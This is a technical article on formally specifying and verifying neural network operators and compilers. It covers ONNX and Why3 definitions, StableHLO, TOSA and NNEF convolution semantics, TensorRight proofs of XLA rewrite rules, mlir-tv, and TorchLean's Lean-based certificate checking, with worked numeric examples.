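According to Critical Software, the SAIV paper also shows how to prove properties of networks, such as robustness. The repository specifies a logistic regression, a model small enough to follow by hand. The model multiplies the inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It assigns one label if the result is above 0.5 and the other if it is below.

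Adding a sigmoid to the first section's two-operator network gives such a model, σ(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5). At the input (1, 0), the number before the sigmoid is 2.5. If each input may change by up to 0.1, this number changes by at most 0.1 · (2 + 1) = 0.3, so it stays at 2.2 or above. Since σ(0) = 0.5 and σ is increasing, the label cannot change. In general, a logistic regression is robust at x to changes of up to ε in each input if

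|w·x + b| > ε · Σ|wᵢ|,

where w contains the weights and b is the constant.

The argument uses only the definitions of MatMul, Add and Sigmoid. When the same definitions serve as the specification of the C code, each operator has the same meaning in the property and in the program. The verifiers in VNN-COMP do not provide this link between the property and the program that runs.

Two gaps remain even in this small case, and the first concerns rounding. If the C code for Sigmoid calls the C library's exponential function, the proof has to assume something about that function. Here it need only assume that the computed value of e⁻ᶻ never exceeds 1 when z is positive, because 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) then cannot round to less than 0.5. Other properties need stronger assumptions.

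The second gap is between the ONNX file and Why3. The repository describes its network in Why3's language, so anyone starting from an ONNX file has to translate the graph and its weights first. If a weight is mistranslated, every later proof is about a different network. Large networks are also harder to verify this way, because a general proof platform lacks the specialised methods that tools such as α,β-CROWN use to handle them.

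### The order in which a graph runs

Defining individual operators does not by itself define what a whole ONNX file means. *Verified Computational Graph for Safety-Critical ML*, by João Machado, Ricardo Silva and four colleagues, addresses this problem. It was on the program for 19 July 2026 at OVERLAY, a workshop in Lisbon on AI and formal verification. According to Critical Software, the paper presents a non-deterministic formal semantics for running ONNX graphs and an implementation that the researchers proved deterministic and correct.

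The natural source of non-determinism in a graph is the order of the nodes. Take a graph with three nodes:

```
a = Relu(x)
b = Sigmoid(x)
y = Add(a, b)
```

Relu and Sigmoid both need only x, so either can run first. A specification that allows both orders can describe execution as a series of steps, each of which applies the operator of any one node whose inputs are ready and stores the output under its name. Ten independent nodes can run in 3,628,800 different orders.

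Unlike the choice between functions in the set M, the choice of order should not affect the output, and this can be proved with an invariant. Because the graph has no cycles, applying the operators along it defines a correct value for each tensor. The invariant is that every tensor stored so far has its correct value. It holds at the start, when only the inputs and weights are present. If it holds before a step, the chosen node receives correct inputs and therefore stores a correct output. Each step finishes one more node, so the run ends, and y then has its correct value whatever the order. Critical Software lists inductive invariants of this kind among the properties that the paper shows how to verify.

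An implementation can then pick one order, such as the order in which the file lists the nodes, and the result still applies. A loose specification lets other runtimes pick a different order, perhaps to save memory, and still be correct. The argument assumes that operators always return the same output for the same input, so it excludes random-number operators.

It also assumes that nobody overwrites a stored tensor. Suppose a runtime computes y = Add(Relu(x), x) and saves memory by writing the result of Relu over x. For x = −3, the correct output is 0 − 3 = −3, but the runtime adds 0 and 0 and returns 0. To prove that a runtime that reuses memory is correct, its developers would have to show that it overwrites a tensor only after every node that needs the old value has read it. A runtime that merges nodes needs a different kind of proof, because it runs a different graph.

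A formal graph semantics would also help with VNN-LIB 2.0. A network theory needs a function for every node output in a model, and the steps above assign a value to exactly these outputs. Together with operator definitions, these steps could fill the largest gap in a network theory for models the profile permits. Someone would still have to define the remaining parts and, to use VNN-LIB's own formal version, translate the definitions from Why3 to Agda. CAISAR is a closer fit because it already builds on Why3 and treats a model as a function without a definition.

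### The first definition and the verified oracle

All of these proofs start from the abstract Why3 definition. No proof can show that this definition matches the ONNX specification, because the specification is written in English. If the small Conv used w[K − 1 − k] in both its definition and its loop, every proof obligation would still hold, but the verified convolution would apply the kernel in reverse.

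SONNX reduces this risk with documents that people can review. An engineer who has never used Why3 can read the formula for Conv, work through the example and object if it differs from what PyTorch does. The ONNX project's approval process lets runtime developers do the same. This review matters more than usual because a wrong definition with a complete proof looks more trustworthy than ordinary code with the same mistake. Someone who can read both the Why3 definition and the document also has to compare them.

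As another check, anyone can run the extracted code on the examples in the informal document and compare its output with PyTorch's on many inputs. With a reversed kernel, for example, the code would return (3, 6) instead of the document's (−3, −6). Tests can miss rare faults, such as those in an optimised program, but they are likely to catch a misreading of the standard because it usually affects a large share of inputs.

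Critical Software uses the verified program mainly as an oracle, a source of correct answers for testing faster programs. The extracted C code follows the definition and does not have to be fast. Optimised code rearranges and merges loops to suit the hardware. Guillaume Iooss of the French institute INRIA points out in the DATE programme that the techniques for making code fast differ greatly from those for proving that it conforms to the model. With an oracle, developers can check optimised code by comparing its outputs with those of the verified program, instead of proving the code correct.

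ONNX's reference implementation already has a similar role, but it has contained bugs that its developers could recognise only by judging it against some other standard. A verified oracle matches its own definition unless the solvers, the extraction or the compiler introduced a bug. In DatTran's case, it would have returned 80 values where ST's tool returned 86, which would have shown that ST's tool was wrong.

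An oracle can also reveal mistakes that don't show up when the trained network is compared with the deployed one. In the previous section's example, the exporter and the code generator handle integer Div incorrectly in the same way. For −7/2, the generated code returns −4, while an oracle that follows ONNX's current rule returns −3.

The comparison is exact for integers. For floating-point operators, the optimised code may add numbers in a different order from the oracle, so testers still need a tolerance, and they can still miss a rare overflow.

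## StableHLO, and proofs that XLA's rewrites preserve meaning

The fast programs that SONNX's verified code is meant to check usually come from a compiler, which rewrites the network's graph before generating machine instructions. Each rewrite is supposed to leave the network's function unchanged, and proving that it does requires definitions of the operators in both the original and rewritten graphs. XLA is a good compiler to study because its operator format is much better defined than ONNX, and researchers have proved many of the compiler's rewrites correct.

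That format is StableHLO, where HLO stands for high-level operations. According to OpenXLA's *StableHLO Specification*, it connects frameworks such as TensorFlow, JAX and PyTorch to compilers such as XLA and IREE. A StableHLO program is a list of operators in which every line gives the types and shapes of the inputs and the output. In simplified notation, the two-operator network from the first section becomes:

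```
t = dot(x, a)       (1×2, 2×1) -> 1×1
d = reshape(c)      (1)        -> 1×1
y = add(t, d)       (1×1, 1×1) -> 1×1
```

The second line is necessary because StableHLO has no implicit broadcasting. An exporter has to write any broadcast into the program, so the verifier's developer can interpret an addition without knowing a broadcasting rule.

### The convolution entry

The entry for convolution lists 19 inputs and 34 numbered constraints, most of them about shapes. One constraint gives the size of the output. For an input of length L with total padding P, a kernel of length K, dilation D and stride S, the output length is

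⌊(L + P − D·(K − 1) − 1) / S⌋ + 1,

or 0 if the kernel doesn't fit. For the layer that ST's importer got wrong, this gives the correct length of 80.

The entry then defines the values in steps. The operator pads the input with zeros, cuts out a window for each output position, reverses the window if the attribute window_reversal is true, multiplies it by the kernel and adds up the products. ONNX's Conv page leaves open whether to reverse the window, but in StableHLO this is a setting in the program, so a verifier that ignores it has a bug. OpenXLA plans to remove the attribute because nobody seems to use it.

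The convolution entry's formula for cutting out the window contains a mistake. The slice operator takes a start, an end and a step, and stops just before the end. For a kernel with K elements and dilation D, the step is D, so the end should be the start plus D·(K − 1) + 1, as in the entry for the pooling operator reduce_window. The convolution formula uses the start plus K instead. For K = 2 and D = 2, a slice that starts at 0 ends before position 2 and selects only position 0. The kernel has two elements, and the multiplication requires equal lengths, so the formula gives no result. The same happens for every dilated kernel with more than one element.

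Developers are unlikely to copy this mistake because the output-size constraint uses the correct span. But someone translating the entry into a proof assistant would have to correct it first, and their theorem would be about the corrected text.

### What StableHLO leaves open

OpenXLA labels many of the remaining gaps, which ONNX mostly doesn't:

| Case | StableHLO's rule |
|---|---|
| Integer division | Discards the fraction, so −7/2 gives −3 |
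| Floating-point exceptions, such as 1/0 | The default result of the IEEE 754 standard |
| Integer overflow | Implementation-defined, unless an operator's entry has its own rule |
| Converting a number that doesn't fit the new type | To be decided |
| Arithmetic on quantized (scaled integer) tensors | Up to the implementation |
| Shapes that turn out not to match at run time | Undefined |
| Accuracy of floating-point results | No guarantee |

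By the usual convention, "implementation-defined" means that each implementation picks a behaviour, so a verifier's developer can find out which one XLA uses. "Undefined" allows any behaviour, including a different result on every run, so a verifier has to prove that the situation can't occur, as with out-of-range values in ONNX's Cast.

The order of additions is also implementation-defined, but within limits. Convolution and matrix multiplication add their products with an operator called reduce. Its specification keeps the terms in sequence and lets the implementation choose a binary tree, which determines where the brackets go. Three terms allow two trees, (a + b) + c and a + (b + c), and ten terms allow 4,862. For the terms 16777216, 1 and −16777216 from the section on floating-point arithmetic, the first tree gives 0 and the second gives 1. StableHLO thus specifies exactly which results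 belong to the set M for a sum, whereas ONNX gives no rule.

The entry for scatter, which writes updates into a tensor, uses the same technique. Scatter applies the updates in an implementation-defined order, so if two updates write 5 and 7 to the same position, either number can remain.

Precision is less clearly specified. Convolution has a precision setting with the values DEFAULT, HIGH and HIGHEST, whose meaning OpenXLA calls "underspecified". The matrix-multiplication operator dot_general has an additional attribute that fixes the number format of the inputs and the running total. For example, a program can request inputs in tf32, a format with 11 significant binary digits, in which 4097 rounds to 4096. A processor that doesn't support the requested format should report an error rather than substitute another. The convolution entry has no such attribute, so a program can specify the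 arithmetic of a dense layer more exactly than that of a convolution.

OpenXLA also maintains a reference interpreter, a C++ program that runs StableHLO operators directly and is written for readability rather than speed. It plays a similar role to ONNX's reference implementation, but reviewers can compare its code with a formula for each operator. The interpreter has to return one result even where the specification permits several. If XLA returns 1 for the sum above and the interpreter returns 0, both results conform to the specification.

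### Convolution in TOSA and NNEF

Other formats set different limits on what an implementation may do. TOSA, the Tensor Operator Set Architecture, comes from the chip designer Arm and targets many kinds of processor. Its specification on ML Platform, a release candidate for version 1.0, defines each operator in pseudocode. Running that pseudocode on a graph has one of three outcomes. An implementation must return the defined result if the outcome is "valid" and report an error if it is "error", but may return anything if it is "unpredictable". Integer overflow is unpredictable, but all other integer results must match the pseudocode exactly.

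TOSA treats an inexact division in the output-length formula as an error, where other formats round. A forum post, *Tosa Conv2D idiv_check constraints*, gives an example from the image classifier ResNet-50. The input has length 224 with three positions of padding at each end, the kernel has length 7, and the stride is 2, so the formula divides 223 by 2. StableHLO rounds down and gets an output length of 112, while TOSA rejects the layer. An exporter can avoid the error by padding the far end with two positions instead of three. The division becomes 222/2, and the function stays the same because the last padded position never falls inside a window.

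Compilers can check rules like this one before a program runs. *Tighten SPIR-V TOSA convolution verification* (Grohmann, April 2026) proposed adding TOSA's shape and type rules for convolution to MLIR, a widely used toolkit for building compilers. The checks apply to TOSA operators in SPIR-V, a format for GPU programs from the industry consortium Khronos. Khronos refers readers to the TOSA specification for the operators' full details, so only one definition still needs maintaining.

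For floating-point sums of products, TOSA bounds the error instead of fixing the order. A tester runs the pseudocode in 64-bit arithmetic to get a reference result. The implementation's 32-bit result may then differ from it by at most

2k · 2⁻²⁴ · Σ|xᵢwᵢ|,

where k is the number of products plus one for the bias. For the three-weight network with x = 1, the reference is 1, k is 4 and the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵. The permitted error is therefore about 16, compared with about 6 for the worst-case bound in the earlier section.

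A bound like this is almost what a proof with a margin needs, since it limits each operator's contribution to ε whatever order the runtime uses. But the specification only requires the check to pass on listed sets of test data, so it doesn't guarantee the bound for other inputs. The precision requirements may also change as Arm tests more implementations. In June 2025, Arm adjusted the rule for powers to match a rule for logarithms that it had already relaxed.

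TOSA also lets an implementation merge several operators into one step if separate implementations of those operators, each with the same or higher precision and each within its own error bound, could have produced the same result. Compiler developers can use this refinement condition to decide whether a merge is legitimate.

NNEF, the Neural Network Exchange Format, also comes from Khronos and has about the same purpose as ONNX. In version 1.0.4, Khronos defines one-dimensional convolution as

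output[i] = Σ input[i·s + j·d − p] · filter[j],

with stride s, dilation d and padding p, and labels it "mathematical correlation", so the kernel isn't reversed. NNEF also has a rule for ties in max pooling, which ONNX lacks: the operator that returns positions picks the first. However, the formulas assume "infinite arithmetics", and Khronos puts the question of what counts as correct execution outside the standard's scope. The format has changed little recently. Khronos lists version 1.0.5, from February 2022, as the current one, with version 2.0 in development.

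On the scale that Valot and colleagues use for precision, the three formats compare as follows:

| Level | StableHLO | TOSA 1.0 | NNEF 1.0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL0, real-number mathematics | Formulas, with a mistake for dilated kernels | Pseudocode | Formulas |
| SL1, machine numbers | Partly: overflow and some conversions are open | Mostly: overflow is unpredictable, and tiny floating-point numbers may become 0 | Out of scope |
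| SL2, order of operations | A set of permitted orders for sums | Not fixed, but with an error limit | Out of scope |

None of these formats fully reaches SL2, and a format for many kinds of hardware probably shouldn't, because a fixed evaluation order slows execution. StableHLO instead allows a set of orders, which suits a proof that two programs are equivalent, while TOSA sets an error limit, which suits a proof with a margin for error.

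### Why a compiler rewrites graphs

A graph rewrite replaces a small part of a graph with another that should compute the same function more efficiently. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper about proving such rewrites correct, gives matrix multiplication as an example. If there is no axis to sum over, the general operator dot only multiplies every element of one tensor by every element of the other. For (1, 2) and (3, 4), the result has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). A compiler can instead expand both tensors to the same shape and get the same result with a more efficient elementwise multiplication. The rule's precondition is that there is no axis to sum over.

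XLA's algebraic simplifier contains hundreds of these rules and runs every time XLA compiles a program. One rewrite often creates a pattern that another rule matches, and a large network contains many matches, so compiling it can involve thousands of rewrites. A wrong rule can change the results of any network that contains its pattern.

At the time of the paper, nobody had verified the rules. XLA's developers relied on unit tests and made rules narrower when they weren't sure of the general case. One rule combines a step that pads an input with zeros and a convolution that then adds its own padding. If the first step adds one zero on the left and the convolution adds two, XLA can drop the first step and have the convolution add three.

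The rule applies only if neither the first step nor the convolution puts zeros between the elements. For the convolution, StableHLO calls this a base dilation of 1. A comment in XLA's code says that combining the two is nontrivial "and we cowardly refuse to think about it".

The difficulty is that the convolution spreads out the first step's zeros as well. Suppose the input is (a, b), the first step adds one zero on the left, and the convolution has a base dilation of 2, which puts one zero between neighbouring elements:

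```
original graph             (a, b) -> (0, a, b) -> (0, 0, a, 0, b)
spread, then add one zero  (a, b) -> (a, 0, b) -> (0, a, 0, b)
spread, then add two       (a, b) -> (a, 0, b) -> (0, 0, a, 0, b)
```

The rewrite therefore has to multiply the first step's padding by the base dilation. If the original convolution has base dilation i and left padding l, and the first step adds q zeros on the left and r between neighbours, the new left padding is l + i·q and the new base dilation is i + i·r. Arora and colleagues proved this general rule with TensorRight, so XLA's developers could use it without the two conditions.

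### One rule from precondition to proof

TensorRight is a language for writing rewrite rules and a program that tries to prove them correct. It treats a tensor as a function from positions to elements and defines each operator by a formula for the element at any position of its output. A rule is correct if both sides have the same shape and the same element at every position, for all tensors and settings that satisfy the precondition.

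One of XLA's rules concerns two ways of cutting a piece out of a tensor. The operator dy-slice takes a start B and a length L. The operator slice, which is more efficient, takes a start B′, an end E and a step P. The rule is

dy-slice(Y, B, L) ⇒ slice(Y, B′, E, P), if E − B′ = L, P = 1 and B′ = B.

For a tensor with one axis, the definitions give the element at position a as:

```
left side    Y[B + a]         for 0 ≤ a < L
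right side   Y[B′ + P·a]      for a ≥ 0 and B′ + P·a < E
```

With P = 1 and B′ = B, the right side is Y[B + a]. Its range is B′ + a < E, that is, a < E − B′. The precondition makes E − B′ equal to L, so both sides have the same elements and the same length.

TensorRight uses Z3, an SMT solver, for this reasoning. Z3 searches for a tensor, settings and a position that satisfy the precondition but give different elements on the two sides of the rule. If there are none, the rule holds. If the condition B′ = B were missing, Z3 could return Y = (1, 2, 3), B = 0, B′ = 1, L = 2 and E = 3, for which the left side is (1, 2) and the right side is (2, 3). A developer can use such a counterexample to repair the rule.

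The proof covers tensors of any length, because Z3 treats Y as an unknown function and the settings as integers of any size. It does not yet cover tensors with more than one axis.

### From two axes to any number

A rule can be correct for vectors and wrong for matrices. Arora and colleagues give an example in which both sides cut a piece out of a tensor and then set part of it to zero. The left side keeps the first half of each axis, rounded up, and the right side keeps every second position. Both then replace an element with zero if all its indices are at least 1. With one axis, only the first element survives, so (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 0) on both sides. For a 3 × 3 matrix with the numbers 1 to 9 in rows, the results differ:

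```
left side     1 2      right side    1 3
              4 0                    7 0
```

Checking a rule separately for every number of axes would never end, so Arora and colleagues prove that each rule has a bound. If the rule holds for every number of axes up to that bound, it holds for any number.

The matrix example shows why such a limit exists. Suppose the two sides differ at position (0, 0, 1) of a tensor with three axes. The zeroing step must not have zeroed that element, which requires an axis with index 0, and the two sides must have read different elements of the original tensor, which requires an axis with a nonzero index. Two axes are enough to meet both conditions, so removing one of the axes with index 0 leaves (0, 1), where the two sides still differ. Every counterexample with three or more axes can be reduced to one with two axes in the same way, so it is enough to check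 tensors with one and two axes.

TensorRight calculates the limit by counting the distinct conditions in a rule and the distinct ways the rule reads its tensors. The slicing rule has no conditions of this kind and reads Y in one way, so the limit is 1. The one-axis proof therefore covers tensors with any number of axes.

In many rules the axes have different roles. A matrix multiplication, for example, sums over some axes and keeps others. TensorRight's language therefore groups axes by role. The program calculates a limit for each group, then sends Z3 one query for every combination within the limits.

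### Which rules have proofs, and in what arithmetic

Arora and colleagues considered 175 rules from XLA's simplifier. TensorRight could express 121 of them and proved 115, almost all in under a second. Of two earlier automatic systems, TASO could express 14 of the rules and verified 6, and PET could express 18 and verified 16. Both systems check rules only for tensors of fixed sizes.

The six rules that TensorRight could express but not prove aren't necessarily wrong. The 54 rules it couldn't express are a larger limitation. Its language has no reshape, for example, because reshape depends on the order of a tensor's elements across all its axes. Turning a 2 × 3 tensor into a 3 × 2 one moves elements between rows, so no rule that treats each axis by itself can describe it. Reshape is common, and even the two-operator network above needs it.

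The proofs are at level SL0, where a tensor's elements can be true or false, integers of any size, or real numbers, but not machine numbers. A rule that replaces (2x)/2 with x is correct for integers of any size. But in 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around, x = 100 gives 2x = −56, so the original program returns −28 and the rewritten one returns 100. Similarly, a rule that replaces (x + 16777216) − 16777216 with x is correct for real numbers, but in 32-bit floating point it changes the result for x = 1 from 0 to 1.

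Proofs at this level are still useful for verifying a network. If a verifier proves a property over the real numbers and XLA then applies only proved rules, the property also holds for the rewritten graph over the real numbers. Rounding still has to be handled separately, with an error bound ε that covers the rewritten graph, because the processor rounds that graph's operations.

### Proofs that don't assume an order of addition

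Some rewrites are also correct in floating point, and a proof can show this by assuming less about addition. TensorRight partly does this. It can't write out a sum of unknown length, so it leaves the sum as a symbol and treats it specially in the proof. For the padding rule, both convolutions add the same products for each output element, so their sums are equal as long as the processor adds them by the same method both times.

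Bang and colleagues based their 2022 tool, mlir-tv, on this idea. It uses an SMT solver to compare a program before and after an MLIR compiler transforms it. The solver uses an approximate description of floating-point arithmetic, in which a sum is an abstract function of its terms with no fixed order. If the two programs agree for every such function, they agree for every actual order of addition that the function could represent. If the comparison fails, mlir-tv tries again with a more precise description.

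The rewrite of a transposed matrix product is easy to verify. If S denotes the abstract sum, one element of the original might be S(a₁b₁, a₂b₂, a₃b₃), and the rewritten program computes S(b₁a₁, b₂a₂, b₃a₃). Swapping the factors of a floating-point product doesn't change its value, so both programs apply S to the same terms. The proof doesn't need to bound rounding errors or choose an order of summation.

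The price is that the comparison rejects some valid rewrites. Suppose a compiler splits a sum of four terms into two halves so that two processors can work in parallel:

S(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) ⇒ S(S(p₁, p₂), S(p₃, p₄)).

For an arbitrary function S, the two sides can differ, so their equality can't be proved without assuming more about S. StableHLO still permits this rewrite because the right side is one of the five binary trees for four terms. To accept it, a verifier must prove that the set of results the new program can produce is contained in the set the specification allowed for the old program.

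Other rejections are less clearly mistakes. Merging batch normalisation into the preceding convolution preserves the function over the real numbers, but the merged weights round differently, and the result may not match any permitted evaluation order of the original program. A compiler developer who wants this rewrite has to accept a tolerance. TOSA's condition for merged operators could be used to decide whether the change is small enough.

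Using one function S for every sum also assumes that the runtime adds the same terms in the same way each time. Suppose a program computes a sum s once and then returns s − s, which is 0. To avoid storing s, a compiler might compute the sum twice:

```
before   s = sum(p);  y = s − s
after    y = sum(p) − sum(p)
```

With a single S, both versions return 0. But a runtime could use a different tree for each of the two sums, perhaps because it merges them with different neighbouring operators. For the terms 16777216, 1 and −16777216, the second version could then return 1 or −1. A proof method that covers this has to use a separate function for each sum, and it would correctly reject the rewrite.

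### From XLA's code to the rule that was proved

Arora and colleagues describe their semantics as the first formalisation of a sizable subset of the operators in a production tensor language. They wrote it by hand, so the proofs depend on how well the semantics match XLA. A written specification makes the match easier to check, because a reviewer can compare TensorRight's definition of an operator with a formula. For ONNX's Conv, a reviewer would have to compare the definition with common practice.

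The specification is not a formal semantics, however. OpenXLA writes its formulas in a notation based on Python and acknowledges that parts of this notation have no exact definition, hoping that readers will find it "intuitively understandable". The mistake in the convolution entry also shows that anyone translating the specification into a formal semantics has to use judgement.

Small differences in a definition can decide whether a rule is true. Under StableHLO's size formulas, the general padding rule fails for an input of length 0 with a kernel of length 1, one zero added on the left and a base dilation of 2. Padding the input first produces a tensor of length 1, dilation leaves that length unchanged, and the output has one element. The rewritten convolution dilates the empty input, which stays empty, and then adds 1 · 2 = 2 zeros, so its output has two elements. Any proof of the general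 rule has to exclude empty inputs or define their dilated size differently. XLA's narrower rule avoids this problem because with a base dilation of 1 both outputs have length 1.

The rules are also written by hand. XLA's rewrites are C++ code that searches the graph for a pattern, checks the precondition and builds the replacement, and someone has to read that code and write the rule in TensorRight's language. If the code fails to check that a step is 1, but the person writing the rule includes that condition because it obviously belongs there, the proof succeeds and the compiler still has the bug.

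mlir-tv avoids this transcription by comparing programs before and after compilation, so it examines what the compiler actually produced. It has to repeat the check for every network. Its developers, Bang and colleagues, still had to encode the meaning of each operator, and while doing so they found places where MLIR's specification and implementation disagreed.

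## TorchLean: defining the network inside a proof assistant

TorchLean's users write the network in Lean 4, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. Every operator they use already has a definition there, and the same definition is used to run the network, train it and prove theorems about it. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks proofs step by step, can check a theorem about the network itself rather than an exported copy. TensorRight and mlir-tv instead add proofs to an existing compiler, so somebody first has to work out what its operators mean.

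TorchLean imitates PyTorch's interface, with layers, optimisers and training loops. Users can also import a network trained elsewhere, but this brings back some of the problems of using a model file.

### Tensors, operators and graphs

A shape in TorchLean is either a scalar or n copies of a smaller shape. Let α be the kind of number in use, and let Fin(n) be the set of positions from 0 to n − 1. *TorchLean* then defines a tensor as a function from positions to values:

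```
Tensor_α(scalar)     =  α
Tensor_α(dim(n, s))  =  Fin(n) → Tensor_α(s)
```

A 2 × 3 matrix is thus a function that takes a row number, 0 or 1, and returns a second function that takes a column number and returns an element. The functions are total, so they return a value for every valid position. Lean's type checker rejects any attempt to read any other position. Because the definition doesn't involve memory, proofs about it don't need the row-major arithmetic that SONNX's Why3 refinement proofs require.

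A tensor's shape is part of its type. If one layer returns three numbers and the next expects four, Lean rejects the program before it runs.

Each operator has a tag, such as linear, relu or conv2d. A tag τ has a signature, which lists the shapes of its inputs and output, and a meaning:

⟦τ⟧_α : Tensor_α(s₁) × … × Tensor_α(s_k) → Tensor_α(s).

This function is what ONNX's page for Conv fails to supply. A graph is a list of nodes, each with a tag, the numbers of its parent nodes and an output shape. Parents must have smaller numbers than their children. Here is the first section's network, y = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with a ReLU added:

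```
node 0   input                shape [2]
node 1   linear   parent 0    shape [1]    W = [[2, -1]], b = [0.5]
node 2   relu     parent 1    shape [1]
```

TorchLean evaluates the graph by going down the list and applying each node's function to its parents' values. For the input (0, 1), node 1 is −0.5 and node 2 is 0. Parents come first in the list, so their values are always available when a node needs them, and a proof about the graph can follow the same order.

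TorchLean's developers proved that the conversion from a TorchLean program to such a graph is correct for the simple forward calculations that their verification examples use. For every input, the graph returns the same result as the program or fails with the same error. The theorem has the same form as the converter theorem in the first section, and the developers could state it because the program and the graph both have defined semantics. They leave a theorem for arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

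TorchLean also proves a theorem about backpropagation, the method training uses to calculate derivatives. Over the real numbers, its version of backpropagation returns the exact derivative of the graph's function, provided that each operator's derivative rule is correct. For the network above at (1, 0), that derivative is (2, −1). The theorem excludes inputs where node 1 is exactly 0, because ReLU has no derivative there. Verification needs such a theorem when a property involves derivatives, such as whether a neural controller keeps a system stable.

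### One layer in three kinds of number

The definition of a linear layer,

Linear(x)ᵢ = bᵢ + Σ Wᵢⱼ·xⱼ,

leaves α open, so users can apply it to several kinds of number. Over the real numbers, the example is the formula max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5).

For intervals, the rule splits the weights by sign. To get the lower bound, it multiplies each positive weight by the lower end of its input and each negative weight by the upper end. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the linear layer's lower bound is 2·0 − 1·1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and its upper bound is 2·1 − 1·0 + 0.5 = 2.5. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so TorchLean applies it to both ends and gets [0, 2.5].

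Float32 is harder, because Lean hands its built-in floating-point numbers to the machine and the kernel can't reason about them. TorchLean therefore includes IEEE32Exec, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic written in Lean. The earlier three-weight network, with weights 16777216, 1 and −16777216 and inputs 1, x and 1, is also a linear layer followed by a ReLU. For x between 0.6 and 1, the readings differ:

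| Kind of number | Output of the linear layer | Output of the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | x | x |
| Float32, added from left to right | 0 | 0 |
| Intervals, added from left to right, with float32 ends rounded outwards | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |

Like SONNX's definitions, the float32 version has to specify an order of addition, so a theorem about it applies only to runtimes that provably give the same results.

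TorchLean also has a simpler model of float32, which calculates each operation over the real numbers and then rounds the result. The developers proved that the two models agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result is infinite or NaN, so they can derive error bounds in the simpler model and apply them to the bit-level one. *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, the current description of TorchLean, presents an additional tool that reads an operator's Lean code and proves a bound on its rounding error. Combining these bounds along a graph could supply the ε for a proof with a margin.

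The bit-level model is slow. In one step of a search for a neural controller, Python took about 0.015 seconds and TorchLean took about 1,212 seconds, roughly 80,000 times as long.

### Broadcasting as a typed step

TorchLean's elementwise operators accept only tensors of the same shape. To add a vector to every row of a matrix, the user has to write a separate broadcast, with evidence that Lean checks, showing that the vector's shape can be expanded to the matrix's.

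Suppose a PyTorch program should subtract from each element of a matrix the sum of its row. For the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the sums are 3 and 7. By default PyTorch's sum drops the dimension it has added up, so it returns the shape [2] instead of [2, 1]. Broadcasting then lines the sums up with the columns:

```
intended   (1−3, 2−3)  (3−7, 4−7)   =   (−2, −1)  (−4, −3)
computed   (1−3, 2−7)  (3−3, 4−7)   =   (−2, −5)  ( 0, −3)
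```

Both results are 2 × 2 matrices, so nothing fails. A verifier reading the exported file could correctly prove facts about the second calculation when the network's author intended the first. TorchLean rejects the subtraction until someone writes the broadcast explicitly. For a square matrix, the types allow either broadcast, but the author has to choose one.

The example on TorchLean's *BugZoo* page about shapes is less convincing. It sums a 2 × 3 matrix along its first dimension, where forgetting to keep that dimension is harmless because results of shape [3] and [1, 3] broadcast to the same matrix.

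### A certificate from an outside verifier

Specialised verifiers find tighter bounds than TorchLean, so TorchLean lets an outside program search for bounds and write the result to a file called a certificate. Lean then recalculates the result.

Take the network with the ReLU, with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the claim that y ≤ 2x₁ + 1. Intervals can't prove it. They give y ≤ 2.5, while 2x₁ + 1 can be as low as 1, because they lose the fact that y is large only when x₁ is large. CROWN, the method behind α,β-CROWN, keeps this connection by bounding each node with linear functions of the input. The parts of its certificate that matter here are:

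```
node 0   0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
node 1   z = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, so −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 2.5
node 2   y ≤ (5/6)·z + 5/12 = (5/3)·x₁ − (5/6)·x₂ + 5/6
```

The bound for node 2 is the straight line that meets ReLU at both ends of the interval, at z = −0.5 and z = 2.5. Between those points ReLU lies on or below the line. Subtracting 2x₁ gives

y − 2x₁ ≤ 5/6 − (1/3)·x₁ − (5/6)·x₂ ≤ 5/6,

which is less than 1, so the claim holds.

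Lean goes through the nodes in order and recalculates each bound from the parents' bounds, using the rule for that node's tag, so the check doesn't depend on how the verifier found its bounds. If the file stated that z never exceeds 2, Lean would get 2.5 and reject it. If the file treated the ReLU as always active, so that y = z, Lean would reject that too, because z can be −0.5.

The local checks extend to the whole graph by induction, so if the inputs lie in their declared ranges and each node's rule is sound, every node's value lies within its bounds. TorchLean's developers proved this for interval certificates over a supported set of operators. For linear bounds, TorchLean's *End-to-end CROWN certificate-checking framework (graph dialect)* states the theorem for any variant of CROWN whose rules have been proved sound. Marabou's proof checker, by contrast, receives only the constraints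 that its importer produced, not the network.

According to TorchLean, an accepted certificate becomes a Lean theorem only when the kernel has checked evidence of the acceptance. Lean's `native_decide` shortcut takes a compiled program's answer as a proof, but its users then have to trust the compiler too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let users prove a contradiction this way, and from it Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

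Some certificates get a much weaker check. α,β-CROWN can split the input region into parts, called leaves, and bound each one separately. In the example, splitting at x₁ = 0.25 helps because z is never negative to the right of it, so y = z there and y − 2x₁ is at most 0.5. On the left, the straight-line argument shows that y − 2x₁ is at most 2/3. Together, these bounds prove y ≤ 2x₁ + 0.7, which the single certificate can't.

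According to TorchLean's *Two-Stage Verification Workflows*, as of May 2026, Lean checks only the declared shape and metadata of leaf files from α,β-CROWN, not the calculation of the bounds. If α,β-CROWN made a mistake like its earlier one with average-pooling stride, a leaf file with a wrong bound could pass Lean's checks.

### Thirty queries from ONNX files

TorchLean's developers tested the system on 30 queries in the style of VNN-COMP, about fully connected classifiers of handwritten digits. The paper does not give the networks' sizes. A Python script read each ONNX file and its VNN-LIB query and wrote them out in a form that Lean could import:

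| Program that calculated the bounds | Method | Queries proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds with imported ReLU slopes | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| Outside verifier on a CPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| Outside verifier on a GPU | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

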